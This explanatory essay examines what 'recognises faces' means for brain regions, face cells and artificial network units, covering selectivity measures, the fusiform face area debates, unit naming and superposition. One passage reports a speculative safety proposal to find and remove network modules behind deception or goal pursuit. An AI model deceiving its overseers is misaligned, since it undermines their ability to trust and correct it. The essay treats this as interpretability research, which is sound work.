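# Do parts of brains and neural networks "recognise faces"? Functional labels as abstractions

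## What it means to say that a part of a system recognises faces

"This part recognises faces" is a functional label, a short description of what one part of a larger system does. Neuroscientists apply such labels to regions of the brain and to single brain cells. The best-known case is the fusiform face area (FFA), which Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues discovered in the 1990s. It lies on the underside of the human temporal lobe and responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Researchers also label components of artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image and language systems, as face detectors or car detectors.

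In both fields, the label "recognises faces" usually starts as a summary of one kind of experiment, and readers then take it to cover more. It can mean at least five things, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Reading | What it claims | Studies that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The part responds more to faces than to other things | Recordings of responses to faces and to other images |
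| Exclusivity | The part responds to nothing except faces | Recordings with as wide a range of images as possible |
| Necessity | Face recognition fails without the part | Brain damage; in networks, ablation (switching units off) |
| Sufficiency | Activating the part produces a face percept, or a report of one | Electrical stimulation; in networks, steering (raising or lowering chosen activity) |
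| Computation | The part carries out an operation specific to faces | Models that predict responses; comparisons of how the part handles faces and objects |

A part that responds only to faces must also prefer faces. Otherwise the claims are largely independent, and in real cases one can be true without another. Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, counts primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, as obviously crucial for seeing faces. But it is just as crucial for seeing places and bodies, so nobody calls it a face area. A part can also prefer faces without having any demonstrable effect on what a person sees. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports an experiment that applied current to the brains of human volunteers and tied some face-selective sites, but not all, to the conscious perception of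 faces.

The claim about computation is harder to test, because finding a part and switching it on or off doesn't show what computation it performs. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a cash register, using three levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add in decimal or binary. At the implementation level, it might use gears or silicon. A technician could find a component that the register needs to produce a total and still not know whether the register adds in decimal or binary.

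Disputes over such labels are about two centuries old. Franz Joseph Gall, a Viennese physician, assigned some 27 mental faculties to separate parts of the brain by feeling bumps on the skull. Pierre Flourens damaged the brains of pigeons and rabbits and concluded that all the faculties share the same tissue. Paul Broca then traced speech to the left frontal lobe by studying a patient who could say only "tan". *Functional Specificity in the Human Brain* (Kanwisher, 2016) describes how scientists came to agree about basic sensation and movement but continued to disagree about higher abilities, including face recognition.

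### Recording from a brain

Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, signal to one another by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's response to an image is usually its firing rate over a short window after the image appears. Much of the research on faces concerns the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a large region for recognising objects. It contains face patches, which are clusters of neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Each of these neurons is called a face cell.

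An electrode close to a cell can pick up its individual spikes, with timing accurate to the millisecond, but this method requires surgery and samples few cells. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, used recent high-density probes to record from macaques that looked at 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 of other objects. They recorded 310 visually responsive cells in one face patch, and their main analyses of that patch use only the 151 cells whose responses to both faces and objects their model could predict. Other electrodes pick up several neighbouring cells at once, so a "site" in a study that uses them may be a small group of cells.

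Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery. It relies on blood flow rising in response to the energy demands of active tissue. The image consists of small cubes called voxels, each of which can represent a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* explains that the signal follows the input a region receives, and the processing within it, more closely than the spikes it sends out. The link to energy use also has exceptions. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) reported in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the signal (BOLD, for blood-oxygen-level dependent) can move in the opposite direction to the tissue's oxygen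 consumption.

To find the FFA in a particular person, researchers run a functional localiser, a short scan that compares responses to faces and objects. They then measure how the region responds to new images. According to Kanwisher, the signal might typically rise 2% above its resting level for a preferred image and 1% for another. This difference is large for the method, but the signal is an average over a great many cells, so a region can respond more strongly to faces even if many of its cells do not.

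### Units, layers and training

An artificial neural network is a long calculation in many small steps. Each step is a unit, the counterpart of a neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In a typical image network, each unit outputs one number per image at each position, with no spikes and no noise. The first layer of units receives the pixel values, each later layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "bicycle".

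In training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring the error in its answers and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. Nobody assigns jobs to individual units. *An optimized solution for face recognition* (Michalowski, 2022) describes a network that the neuroscientist Katharina Dobs trained to tell apart more than 1,700 people and hundreds of kinds of objects. Dobs gave it no hint about which images were faces, but some units in its later layers came to specialise in faces.

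Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a pattern of activity, in one unit or many, that they take to stand for one concept. Units and features often don't correspond one to one. For example, a polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so no single label fits it.

### Detecting a face and identifying one

"Recognising" a face can mean detecting that one is present or identifying whose it is. According to *Own-race and own-age biases facilitate visual awareness of faces under interocular suppression*, detection depends on what all faces have in common and identification on what distinguishes them. What they have in common is largely an arrangement, with two eyes above a mouth, whereas *Face detection mechanisms* links telling individuals apart to fine details that the viewer has to learn. Some people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, detect faces well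 but are severely impaired at telling them apart, so a part of a system that serves one task need not serve the other.

The same cells may first detect faces and then distinguish between them. Shi and colleagues worked out which image properties drove each face cell, separately for faces and for objects. For the first 100 milliseconds or so after an image appeared, the two sets of properties agreed and were suited to detecting faces. Then, within less than 20 milliseconds, the cells' tuning to faces changed, and their later responses were better at distinguishing individuals. Objects did not trigger this change. This is direct evidence for a face-specific computation. Shi and colleagues found it by tracking the responses through time, since an average over the whole response would have blurred the two stages together.

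### Selectivity and d′

Selectivity is how much more strongly a part responds to one category than to others. A common score is d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the mean responses to two categories, in standard deviations:

d′ = (M_faces − M_objects) / √[(S²_faces + S²_objects) / 2]

M is the mean response to a category, and S is the standard deviation of the responses within that category. A score of zero means no preference, and a negative score means a preference for objects.

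The figures in this example are invented. A cell fires 5 spikes a second while the screen is blank, 20 on average for an object and 30 on average for a face. Within each category the standard deviation is 10. Then

d′ = (30 − 20) / √[(100 + 100) / 2] = 10 / 10 = 1.

That is a clear preference, but the average object still makes the cell fire at four times its resting rate. Suppose an experimenter shows 100 faces and 900 objects and treats any response above 25 spikes a second as a sign of a face. If the responses follow a bell curve, about 69 faces and 278 objects will exceed that threshold. Four out of five images above the threshold are objects, mostly because the set contains many more objects than faces. With equal numbers of each, about 69% of the images above the threshold would be faces.

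If the means stay the same and the standard deviation falls to 2.5, d′ rises to 4, and about 98 faces but only about 20 objects fall above the same line. An observer could then tell faces from objects quite reliably from this cell alone. But the average object still quadruples the cell's firing, so even a very high d′ is no evidence that a cell responds only to faces.

Another common measure, the face selectivity index, leaves out the spread. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* defines it as the response to faces minus the response to objects, divided by their sum, with both responses measured from the resting level. A cell that responds twice as strongly to faces as to objects scores 0.33. The invented cell scores (25 − 15) / (25 + 15) = 0.25 in both versions, although d′ went from 1 to 4.

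Researchers also use different thresholds for calling a cell a "face cell". Shi and colleagues used fMRI to find two face patches and found that only 54.5% of cells in one and 51.6% in the other had a d′ of at least 0.2. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, required a d′ above 1. On the bell-curve assumption, with equal spreads, a randomly chosen face evokes a stronger response than a randomly chosen object 56% of the time at a d′ of 0.2 and 76% of the time at a d′ of 1. In *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, the average d′ for electrode arrays at face patches ranged from 1.46 in one monkey to 3.71 in another, against 0.15 for an array in primary visual cortex. Those scores come from comparing responses to photographs with prominent faces and responses to photographs without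 faces or animals, and a different comparison set would give different scores.

The choice of images matters most when testing whether a part responds to only one kind of thing. Kanwisher has pointed out that any of the vast number of untested images might excite a region more than its supposed favourites do. Recordings can therefore refute a claim of exclusivity but never fully establish it. The claim is already false for the FFA if taken literally, because the FFA also responds to non-face objects, although Kanwisher's 2010 review reported that none had produced more than half the response to faces. Whether such a response is a mistake or part of a broader function is a philosophical problem that selectivity scores cannot settle.

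### Why interpretability took up the comparison

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and He and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have decades of experience with a comparably difficult system, the brain. They also expect neuroscientists to have warnings to share, such as that the activity of single neurons often reveals little about how a whole system computes.

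The AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that mapping a skill to a brain region rarely explains how the skill works but makes later research much easier. Neural networks might develop comparable modules during training, without anyone designing them. Ngo borrowed a definition under which a network is modular to the extent that it divides into groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Tests on simple networks had found some structure of this kind. If the groups also match functions, safety researchers might look for the module behind deception or the pursuit of goals and set its weights to zero. Further training could then restore any useful abilities lost with it. Ngo also suggested, as a highly speculative idea, training a system to misbehave in limited ways so that the bad behaviour would collect in a module that engineers could remove.

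For this plan to work, the module must not only have a preference but also be necessary for the unwanted behaviour, or the behaviour will continue after the module is removed. It must also do little else, or removing it will destroy abilities that people want to keep. Ngo acknowledged that the evidence on whether structural modules match functions was mixed, and cited polysemantic units as a reason to doubt that they do.

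One reader of the essay also pointed out that long connections use more of a brain's resources, which gives nearby neurons a reason to form modules, while a standard network has no penalty for distance. This weakens the case for expecting modules in ordinary networks, though engineers can produce modular networks by placing units on an imaginary plane and penalising long connections during training. Another reader questioned whether the reported differences in modularity between networks were large enough to matter. A third objected to the premise that people should expect to understand networks in roughly the way they understand brains, except where they have reasons to think otherwise. With that exception, the reader argued, one could say the same of networks and houses. Ngo still believed the premise but rewrote the opening to rely on a weaker one.

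In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, argued that artificial neural networks are far easier to study than brains, and listed six advantages. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and can run more tests whenever they need to. They have every connection and its exact weight, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. There are also fewer distinct units to study, because many image networks reuse one set of weights at every position in the picture. By Olah's count, the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in human primary visual cortex.

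The other three advantages concern experiments. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and alters it step by step to excite a chosen unit as much as possible. Features appear in the picture because they raise the unit's activity, which helps researchers tell a detector of dog heads from a detector of ears or fur, although the constraints that keep such pictures legible also shape them. Researchers can also switch units off, force them on or rewrite single connections at will. Finally, everyone can work on the identical network, so researchers at different institutions can all check the unit known as 4c:447, which Olah and collaborators regard as a car detector. Olah also sees an ethical advantage in that the work harms no animals, but allows that networks themselves might one day deserve moral concern.

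With this much access, researchers can test nearly all five readings on a single unit in an afternoon. They still have to decide how strong a unit's preference for faces must be before they call it a "face detector". Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analyses quickly find what matters in a circuit, and that they should use the same access to try those analyses on artificial networks.

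In a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, Olah argued that if researchers cannot work out language models, they probably cannot work out the brain either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) accepts that networks are easier to study and that some of the same tools suit both. But it also says that networks differ from brains in fundamental ways, and that many in the audience wanted to understand animals.

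## Recordings from brains: how selective face areas and face cells are

### The face area in the scanner

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) named the FFA in *The fusiform face area*. They scanned 15 people as they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of the 15, part of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold of cortex, was significantly more active when they saw faces than when they saw objects. This comparison is now the standard localiser, but on its own it doesn't rule out other explanations. Faces may hold people's attention better than objects do. Faces also belong to living things, and people usually want to know whose face they are seeing but rarely care which particular chair they are looking at.

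Kanwisher and colleagues therefore marked out the area in each person and ran further comparisons inside it. In five people, the area responded more strongly to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions, and more strongly to front views of faces than to houses. In another five, it responded more strongly to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands. Hands are human and alive too, so this result is evidence against a general response to people or animals. The response to faces remained stronger when the volunteers had to judge whether each picture repeated the one before, which required attention to both faces and hands. Marking out the area in advance also guarded against false positives. A scan covers so many voxels that some will seem to respond more to faces by chance, and new data from a predefined area can show whether the difference is real.

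A follow-up experiment measured the FFA's response to a wider range of pictures. The signal rose 2.0% above its resting level for human faces, 1.5% for whole people, 1.3% for animal heads, 1.0% for human bodies without heads and 0.7% for inanimate objects. The response to faces was nearly three times the response to objects, but objects still raised the signal well above its resting level.

Tong, Nakayama and colleagues (2000), in *Response Properties of the Human Fusiform Face Area*, tested which features of a face the area responds to. Cat faces activated it as strongly as human faces, although cats have fur, no visible lips and differently shaped heads. Faces with the eyes covered produced as strong a response as complete faces, while eyes alone produced a weaker one. Profiles activated the area as strongly as front views, but the response fell as the head turned further away from the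 viewer. Faces assembled from simple geometric shapes produced a much weaker response than real faces and a slightly stronger one than objects. A detector of eyes or heads would have given a different pattern, so "face" describes what the area responds to better than "eyes" or "head" does.

The response to headless bodies was partly due to low scan resolution. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, describe a scan that used voxels of about 4 cubic millimetres instead of the usual 36. It separated two neighbouring areas, one selective for faces but not bodies and the other for bodies but not faces. The larger voxels had averaged the two. A selectivity score from a scanner therefore depends on voxel size.

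### Face cells in monkeys

Because fMRI averages over many cells, it cannot show whether a region's weak response to objects comes from all of its cells or from a minority. Physiologists recording from the macaque temporal lobe had found scattered clusters of face cells, but never a region where they made up more than 20 to 30% of the cells. In *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006) used fMRI to locate the most prominent face patch in each of two monkeys, an area of about 16 square millimetres, then recorded from every cell their electrodes encountered there, 405 in all. The monkeys saw 96 images, 16 each of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns.

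Tsao and colleagues counted a cell as face-selective if its responses to faces and to other images differed by at least a factor of two. All but 8 of 310 visually responsive cells (97%) met this criterion, including some that faces inhibited. Counting only cells that faces excited lowers the figure to 280 (90%). Most cells far exceeded the threshold. The mean face selectivity index was 0.90 in one monkey and 0.87 in the other, equivalent to responding 19 and 14 times as strongly to faces as to other images.

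Scans of the same patch in the same two animals had shown a much weaker preference, with faces producing only 3.1 and 2.2 times the signal for objects. Kanwisher and Yovel concluded that the FFA's weak response to objects might also arise because the scanner blends signals from highly selective tissue and its neighbours. Tsao and colleagues suggested other possible causes, noting that many cells fired briefly when any image appeared or disappeared, and that objects actively inhibited some cells. These effects could all change a blood-flow signal even if no cell had a sustained response to objects.

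Even here the cells did not respond only to faces. In one monkey, a clock and an apple produced clear responses across the population, and in the other the only effective objects were also round. Tsao and colleagues took this as a hint that the cells analyse shape, since faces and clocks are both round. Some individual cells come closer to responding only to faces. Kanwisher and Yovel cite an experiment that tested cells on more than 1,000 natural images. For some of those cells, the 70 most effective images all contained faces, and every other image drew less than a fifth of the maximum response.

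The 97% seems inconsistent with the recordings by Shi and colleagues, in which only about half the cells in two face patches reached a d′ of 0.2. Part of the gap arises because the studies used different measures. A cell that fires strongly for a few faces and barely responds to anything else can have an index near 1, but its d′ will be modest because its responses to faces vary so much. Shi and colleagues also used far more objects than Tsao and colleagues, who showed 80 images without faces. Differences between the patches, or in the cells that each kind of electrode picks up, may account for the rest.

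The patch also held information about individual faces. Tsao and colleagues recorded the responses of 94 cells and used a simple program to identify which of the 96 images had caused them, by finding the closest match among earlier responses. For faces, the program picked the right image 74% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, and it always got the category right. Its accuracy peaked 133 milliseconds after the image appeared for category and at 192 milliseconds for identity, which fits the later discovery that face cells change their tuning partway through a response. So the same small piece of cortex contains the information an observer would need both to detect a face and to identify it.

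### Single neurons in two patients

Recordings from single neurons in the human fusiform gyrus are rare, because surgeons place electrodes there only for medical reasons. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron* (Laurent, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from two men who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their epileptic seizures. The main figures resemble those from monkeys. Among neurons that responded to images, 98.1% in one patient and 86.6% in the other were face-selective. But "face-selective" has a different meaning here than in the monkey studies, and in the second patient it includes neurons that almost nobody would call face cells.

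The patients watched images at a rate of six a second. Every fifth image was a face, so faces appeared 1.2 times a second. A neuron that responds to faces as it does to other images should show a rhythm at six cycles a second. If it responds differently to faces, its firing will also rise or fall 1.2 times a second. Laurent and colleagues measured the strength of this slower rhythm, together with its multiples, and compared it with the random fluctuation at neighbouring frequencies. They called a neuron face-selective if chance would produce a rhythm that strong in fewer than one case out of 20.

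A neuron passes this threshold if its responses to faces and objects differ reliably, whatever the size or direction of the difference. A neuron that fires only slightly more to faces can pass, and so can one that fires less to faces. A neuron tuned to roundness could also pass if the faces were rounder than the other images. By contrast, Tsao and colleagues required at least a twofold difference.

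| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the electrode | Outer part of the left fusiform gyrus, in the FFA | Inner part of the right fusiform gyrus, outside the FFA |
| fMRI signal there | Higher for faces than for objects | Lower for faces than for objects |
| Visually responsive neurons | 52 | 127 |
| Face-selective at the 5% level | 51 (98.1%) | 110 (86.6%) |
| Face-selective at the 1% level | 45 (86.5%) | 99 (77.9%) |
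| Of those at the 1% level, fired more to faces | 40 | 4 |
| Of those at the 1% level, fired less to faces | 5 | 95 |

At the stricter level, 40 of 52 responsive neurons (77%) in the first patient preferred faces, compared with 4 of 127 (3%) in the second. About a third of the neurons that fired less to faces than to objects showed no general response to images, so faces seem to have pushed them below their resting rate.

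The first patient's neurons support the view that the FFA responds more to faces than to other things, though they come from one person with epilepsy. Laurent and colleagues also found that the blood-flow signal changed in the same direction as most neurons' firing in both places, which gives fMRI researchers some reassurance. One could also tell from the second patient's neurons when a face had appeared, because a dip in firing is as informative as a rise. If "recognises faces" meant only that activity reliably differs when a face is present, the label would apply to the tissue beside the FFA as much as to the FFA itself.

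Much other cortex would too. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* reports face-selective signals from electrodes ranging from the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, to the front of the temporal lobe. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*, which draws on recordings from 84 people, finds that the signal is by far the largest in the outer part of the right fusiform gyrus, the usual site of the FFA. The FFA is the peak of a wide distribution, and researchers decide where to draw its border.

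### Faces or expertise

Almost everyone has had a lifetime of practice at telling faces apart, but few people have comparable practice with houses or hands. Comparing faces with such objects therefore also compares expert with inexpert seeing. Tarr and Gauthier (2000), in *FFA*, argued that practice is the important difference, and that faces are a category in which nearly everyone is expert. They kept the initials but proposed renaming the region the "flexible fusiform area", which in their view distinguishes members of a category from one another and does so automatically once a person has become an expert.

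Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and their collaborators tested the idea by training people to tell apart Greebles, a family of invented objects, and scanning their brains as they learned. Faces become much harder to recognise upside down, more so than most objects, so a growing difference between responses to upright and inverted Greebles would suggest that people had begun to see Greebles as they see faces. This difference grew with training in the FFA region. Gauthier and colleagues then studied bird experts and car experts, whose right FFA responded more to the objects of their expertise than to control objects. A separate test of skill predicted how strongly each person's FFA responded to birds relative to cars.

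Kanwisher and Yovel disputed both results. They pointed out that Greebles look somewhat like faces or bodies, so a face area might respond to them for that reason. Gauthier and colleagues had reported only the difference between upright and inverted Greebles, which doesn't show whether trained people responded nearly as strongly to Greebles as to faces. They had also defined the FFA as a square more than a centimetre on a side, large enough to include neighbouring tissue that responds preferentially to bodies. Three later training experiments used objects that did not resemble faces or bodies. None found a significant increase in the FFA, though all three found one in a nearby region that responds to object shape in general.

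For birds and cars, one further experiment repeated the result, another found a marginal trend and a third found no effect. Where the effect appeared, the response to faces was still at least twice the response to the experts' own objects. Kanwisher and Yovel suspected that attention caused the effect, since bird experts will look harder at birds. Two findings favour their explanation. First, expertise also raised activity outside the FFA, in one experiment more than inside it. Second, skill was linked to FFA activity when people judged where an object was, but not when they judged which object it was, even though the latter task is the one that should require expertise.

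A broader version of the hypothesis holds that the FFA is used whenever someone tells similar things apart, with or without expertise. Yovel and Kanwisher had people compare pairs of faces and pairs of houses. The houses differed in their windows and doors, or in the spacing between them, just as the faces differed in their eyes and mouths. The two tasks were equally difficult, but the FFA responded about three times as strongly during the face task. This is good evidence against the broader version, but weaker evidence against the expertise hypothesis itself, because the volunteers were not experts in houses.

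Tong and colleagues argued that if practice explained the FFA's response, cat faces should have produced a weaker response than human faces, because people have far more practice with human faces. An advocate of expertise could reply that skill with human faces carries over to other faces. The argument also assumes that cat faces produced as strong a response as human faces, which is less certain given the follow-up experiment, where animal heads produced a signal of 1.3% and human heads 1.7%.

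One foundation of the dispute was a 1986 report that dog experts have unusual trouble recognising upside-down dogs, but *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes that a later attempt to replicate it failed. On the expertise side, *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists further expertise effects in the FFA, including for chess and Digimon cartoon characters, and describes the debate as ongoing. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, published in 2023, says that researchers still discuss both positions, and revisits whether the Greeble effect came from training or from the Greebles' resemblance to faces.

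The remaining dispute has fairly little bearing on the label. Practice may add to the FFA's response to birds or cars, but the evidence that Kanwisher and Yovel reviewed gives no reason to think that it makes the area respond to them as it does to faces, so "prefers faces" applies either way. Whether people are born with this preference or acquire it through experience is a separate question, since a region that acquired its preference entirely through practice could still be a face area in an adult.

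### Information about objects in the face area

The other major challenge came from a different way of analysing scans. Kanwisher and colleagues had averaged the signal over a region and asked which category raised it most. In 2001, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues looked instead at the pattern across voxels in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. Their six volunteers saw faces, cats, five categories of man-made objects and nonsense pictures. Each category produced its own pattern of stronger and weaker responses across the underside of the temporal lobe. Haxby and colleagues could identify which category a person was looking at by matching a new pattern to the most similar known one. Researchers call this decoding.

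Then they removed the regions that responded most strongly to a category and tried to decode it from the rest. They could still tell that someone was looking at a face, for example, from voxels that responded more strongly to other categories. When Haxby and colleagues instead kept only a region that responded most strongly to one category, the pattern within it still distinguished all the categories. They concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in a widely distributed and overlapping way. Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) followed up in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, whose subtitle includes the question of whether there is a "face" area. They used an artificial neural network as the decoder, and it classified 83% of new cases correctly.

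The two analyses conflict less than that question suggests. A region can respond more strongly to faces than to other objects even if other regions also carry information about faces. Haxby's first result is therefore compatible with the FFA's selectivity, though it rules out the idea that the brain keeps information about faces only in the FFA. The second result is a more serious challenge, because if the FFA's weak responses to shoes and chairs help people to recognise those objects, then the FFA is a general object area that responds most strongly to faces.

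Kanwisher and Yovel gave several reasons to doubt that. Two studies, one in humans and one in monkeys, found that response patterns within face-selective patches did not distinguish between kinds of non-face objects, contrary to Haxby's result. In the monkey recordings by Tsao and colleagues, the responses to objects were close to zero, so they could encode little about those objects. And after brain damage, some people can no longer recognise faces but apparently still recognise objects normally. Haxby and other colleagues later conceded that regions preferring faces "are not well suited to object classifications that do not involve faces".

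That concession narrowed the dispute but did not end it, because "not well suited" is a weaker claim than "no information". The responses to objects also appear to be more than noise, since Shi and colleagues' model could predict them in many face-patch cells.

Decoding cannot show whether the brain uses that information. Nearly everything people learn from looking at a face first passes through the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. With a complete recording from the retina, a good enough program could tell faces from houses, but it would be doing work that the rest of the visual system normally does. A decoder applied to the FFA may likewise pick up differences between shoes and chairs that no other part of the brain uses. The same caution applies to information about faces, including the information that allowed them to be identified from monkey cells with 74% accuracy.

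Recordings come closer to showing whether the brain uses a response to recognise faces when the image stays the same and only the viewer's perception changes. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see the two in alternation. Kanwisher and Yovel cite several experiments of this kind in which the FFA responded more strongly while people saw the face. In another experiment, the FFA responded more strongly when volunteers correctly identified a famous face than when they failed to recognise the same person. Its activity showed no such relation to success in identifying cars, guitars or buildings. These results link the FFA to what people see and recognise, and to faces in particular, but the link is still a correlation. Closer attention could both strengthen the response and improve recognition, and the FFA could also be receiving the result of recognition that happens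 elsewhere in the brain.

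## Recordings from artificial networks: units named after what excites them

### How a unit gets its name

To name a unit, a researcher usually starts with the images that excite it most. A program runs a large collection of images through the network, records the unit's activity for each one and sorts the images by activity. If the top 20 all show faces, the researcher will probably call the unit a face detector.

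In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google drew wide attention with a unit of this kind. They trained a network on 10 million unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos. They then tested its units on about 37,000 images, including 13,026 faces, and chose for each unit the activity threshold that best separated faces from everything else. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. It clearly responded more strongly to faces, but it still misclassified nearly 7,000 images.

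A unit looks more selective than it is when judged only by the images that excite it most. With equal numbers of faces and objects, about 69% of the images that drove the invented cell above 25 spikes a second were faces. Above 50 spikes a second, the proportion would be about 94%. Someone who saw only the images in that last group would mistake a cell with a d′ of 1 for a nearly pure face detector.

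Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the researcher's impression with a score. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked where each of some 1,200 concepts appeared, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that its activity exceeded at only 0.5% of positions in the pictures, and marked the parts of each picture above it. They then compared this active area with the area labelled "face", "wheel" and so on, across all the images:

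overlap = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area

The unit was named after the concept with the highest overlap score, as long as that score was above 0.04. Suppose a unit's active area covers 10,000 pixels, the labelled faces cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both. Together the two areas cover 15,000 pixels, so the score is 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.20. That is five times the minimum, even though 70% of the active area lies outside the faces. If the two areas are the same size, a unit can reach 0.04 with only 8% of its active area on faces. Some leniency makes sense because a unit's map is much coarser than the labels, but "face detector" is a generous name for a unit that barely passes.

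The name also depends on which concepts are on the list. If a unit responds strongly to both faces and bodies, researchers will call it a face unit when they compare faces with objects, and a body unit when they compare bodies with objects. Both names correctly describe a preference. In the FFA, a finer scan separated tissue that preferred faces from neighbouring tissue that preferred bodies, but a single unit has no smaller parts to separate.

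Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single units. They mixed a layer's units into random combinations that held the same information, and far fewer of these combinations matched a concept than the original units did. Training had therefore aligned some concepts with individual units, although the task didn't require it.

Text has no comparable set of pictures with labelled regions, so in 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write the names. The model was given passages that strongly excited a unit, marked with the unit's activity at each word, and wrote a short description. A second copy, given only the description and some other text, predicted the unit's activity word by word. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. This is a better test than the top examples alone, because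 the description must also predict when the unit stays quiet. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published descriptions of every unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

A name that fits every photograph a unit responds to may still be too narrow. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. One of its units responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the written word "spider". A researcher who had tested only photographs might have called it a costume detector. Goh and colleagues likened such units to cells in the human temporal lobe that respond both to photographs of a famous person and to the person's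 written name.

### The cat-and-car unit

The most famous unit without an obvious name is 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responded to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these had something in common and decided they did not. Feature visualisation produced pictures containing cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked like separate targets, so they regarded the unit as polysemantic.

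The leading explanation for why training would produce such a unit was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by having concepts share units. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two units represent five concepts. One way to do this is to treat the two units' activities as the coordinates of a point on a plane and assign each concept an arrow from the centre of a regular pentagon to a different corner. To read off a concept, one measures how far the point lies along its arrow.

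If only "dog" is present, at strength 1, then "dog" reads 1 and no other concept reads more than 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. But if two concepts that are not neighbours on the pentagon are present together, their arrows partly cancel. Each reads only 0.19, while the absent concept between them reads 0.62 and is the only one to pass the threshold.

The arrangement works well only for concepts that rarely occur together, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars in photographs. It also makes polysemantic units unavoidable, since five arrows cannot all line up with two units. A network with many units could fit in a very large number of almost independent directions.

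The reverse inference, from polysemantic units to superposition, is weaker. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways to get polysemantic units without superposition. In the simplest, a network has two units and only two concepts, but the arrows for the concepts point diagonally between the units. Both units then respond to both concepts, although the concepts don't interfere with each other. So 4e:55 could be polysemantic even if InceptionV1 had more units than concepts to represent.

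As further evidence, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that the car detector 4c:447, two layers before 4e:55, passed its signal to units in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They interpreted this as the network storing "car" across a group of dog units so that later layers could recover it.

If units are mixtures, naming them one at a time will not work. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that single units are not a natural basis for human understanding. Researchers there and elsewhere turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of features from a long list, using only a few at any one time. They then name the features instead of the units. The rewritten activity only approximates the original, so a feature that seems easy to name may partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the original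 network.

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the evidence he had helped to publish. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. *推翻一切！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the new reading of 4e:55, in which the unit detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activity.

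On this account, feature visualisation misled the researchers in 2020. InceptionV1 learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, so a program searching for the picture that most excited a unit tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata and colleagues constrained the program to follow the activity that real images produce, and also looked at what suppressed the unit. They also reinterpreted the dog units, which seem to detect whether an object squarely faces the camera and has two matching sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. Cammarata adds that no later layer reads out "car" from the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

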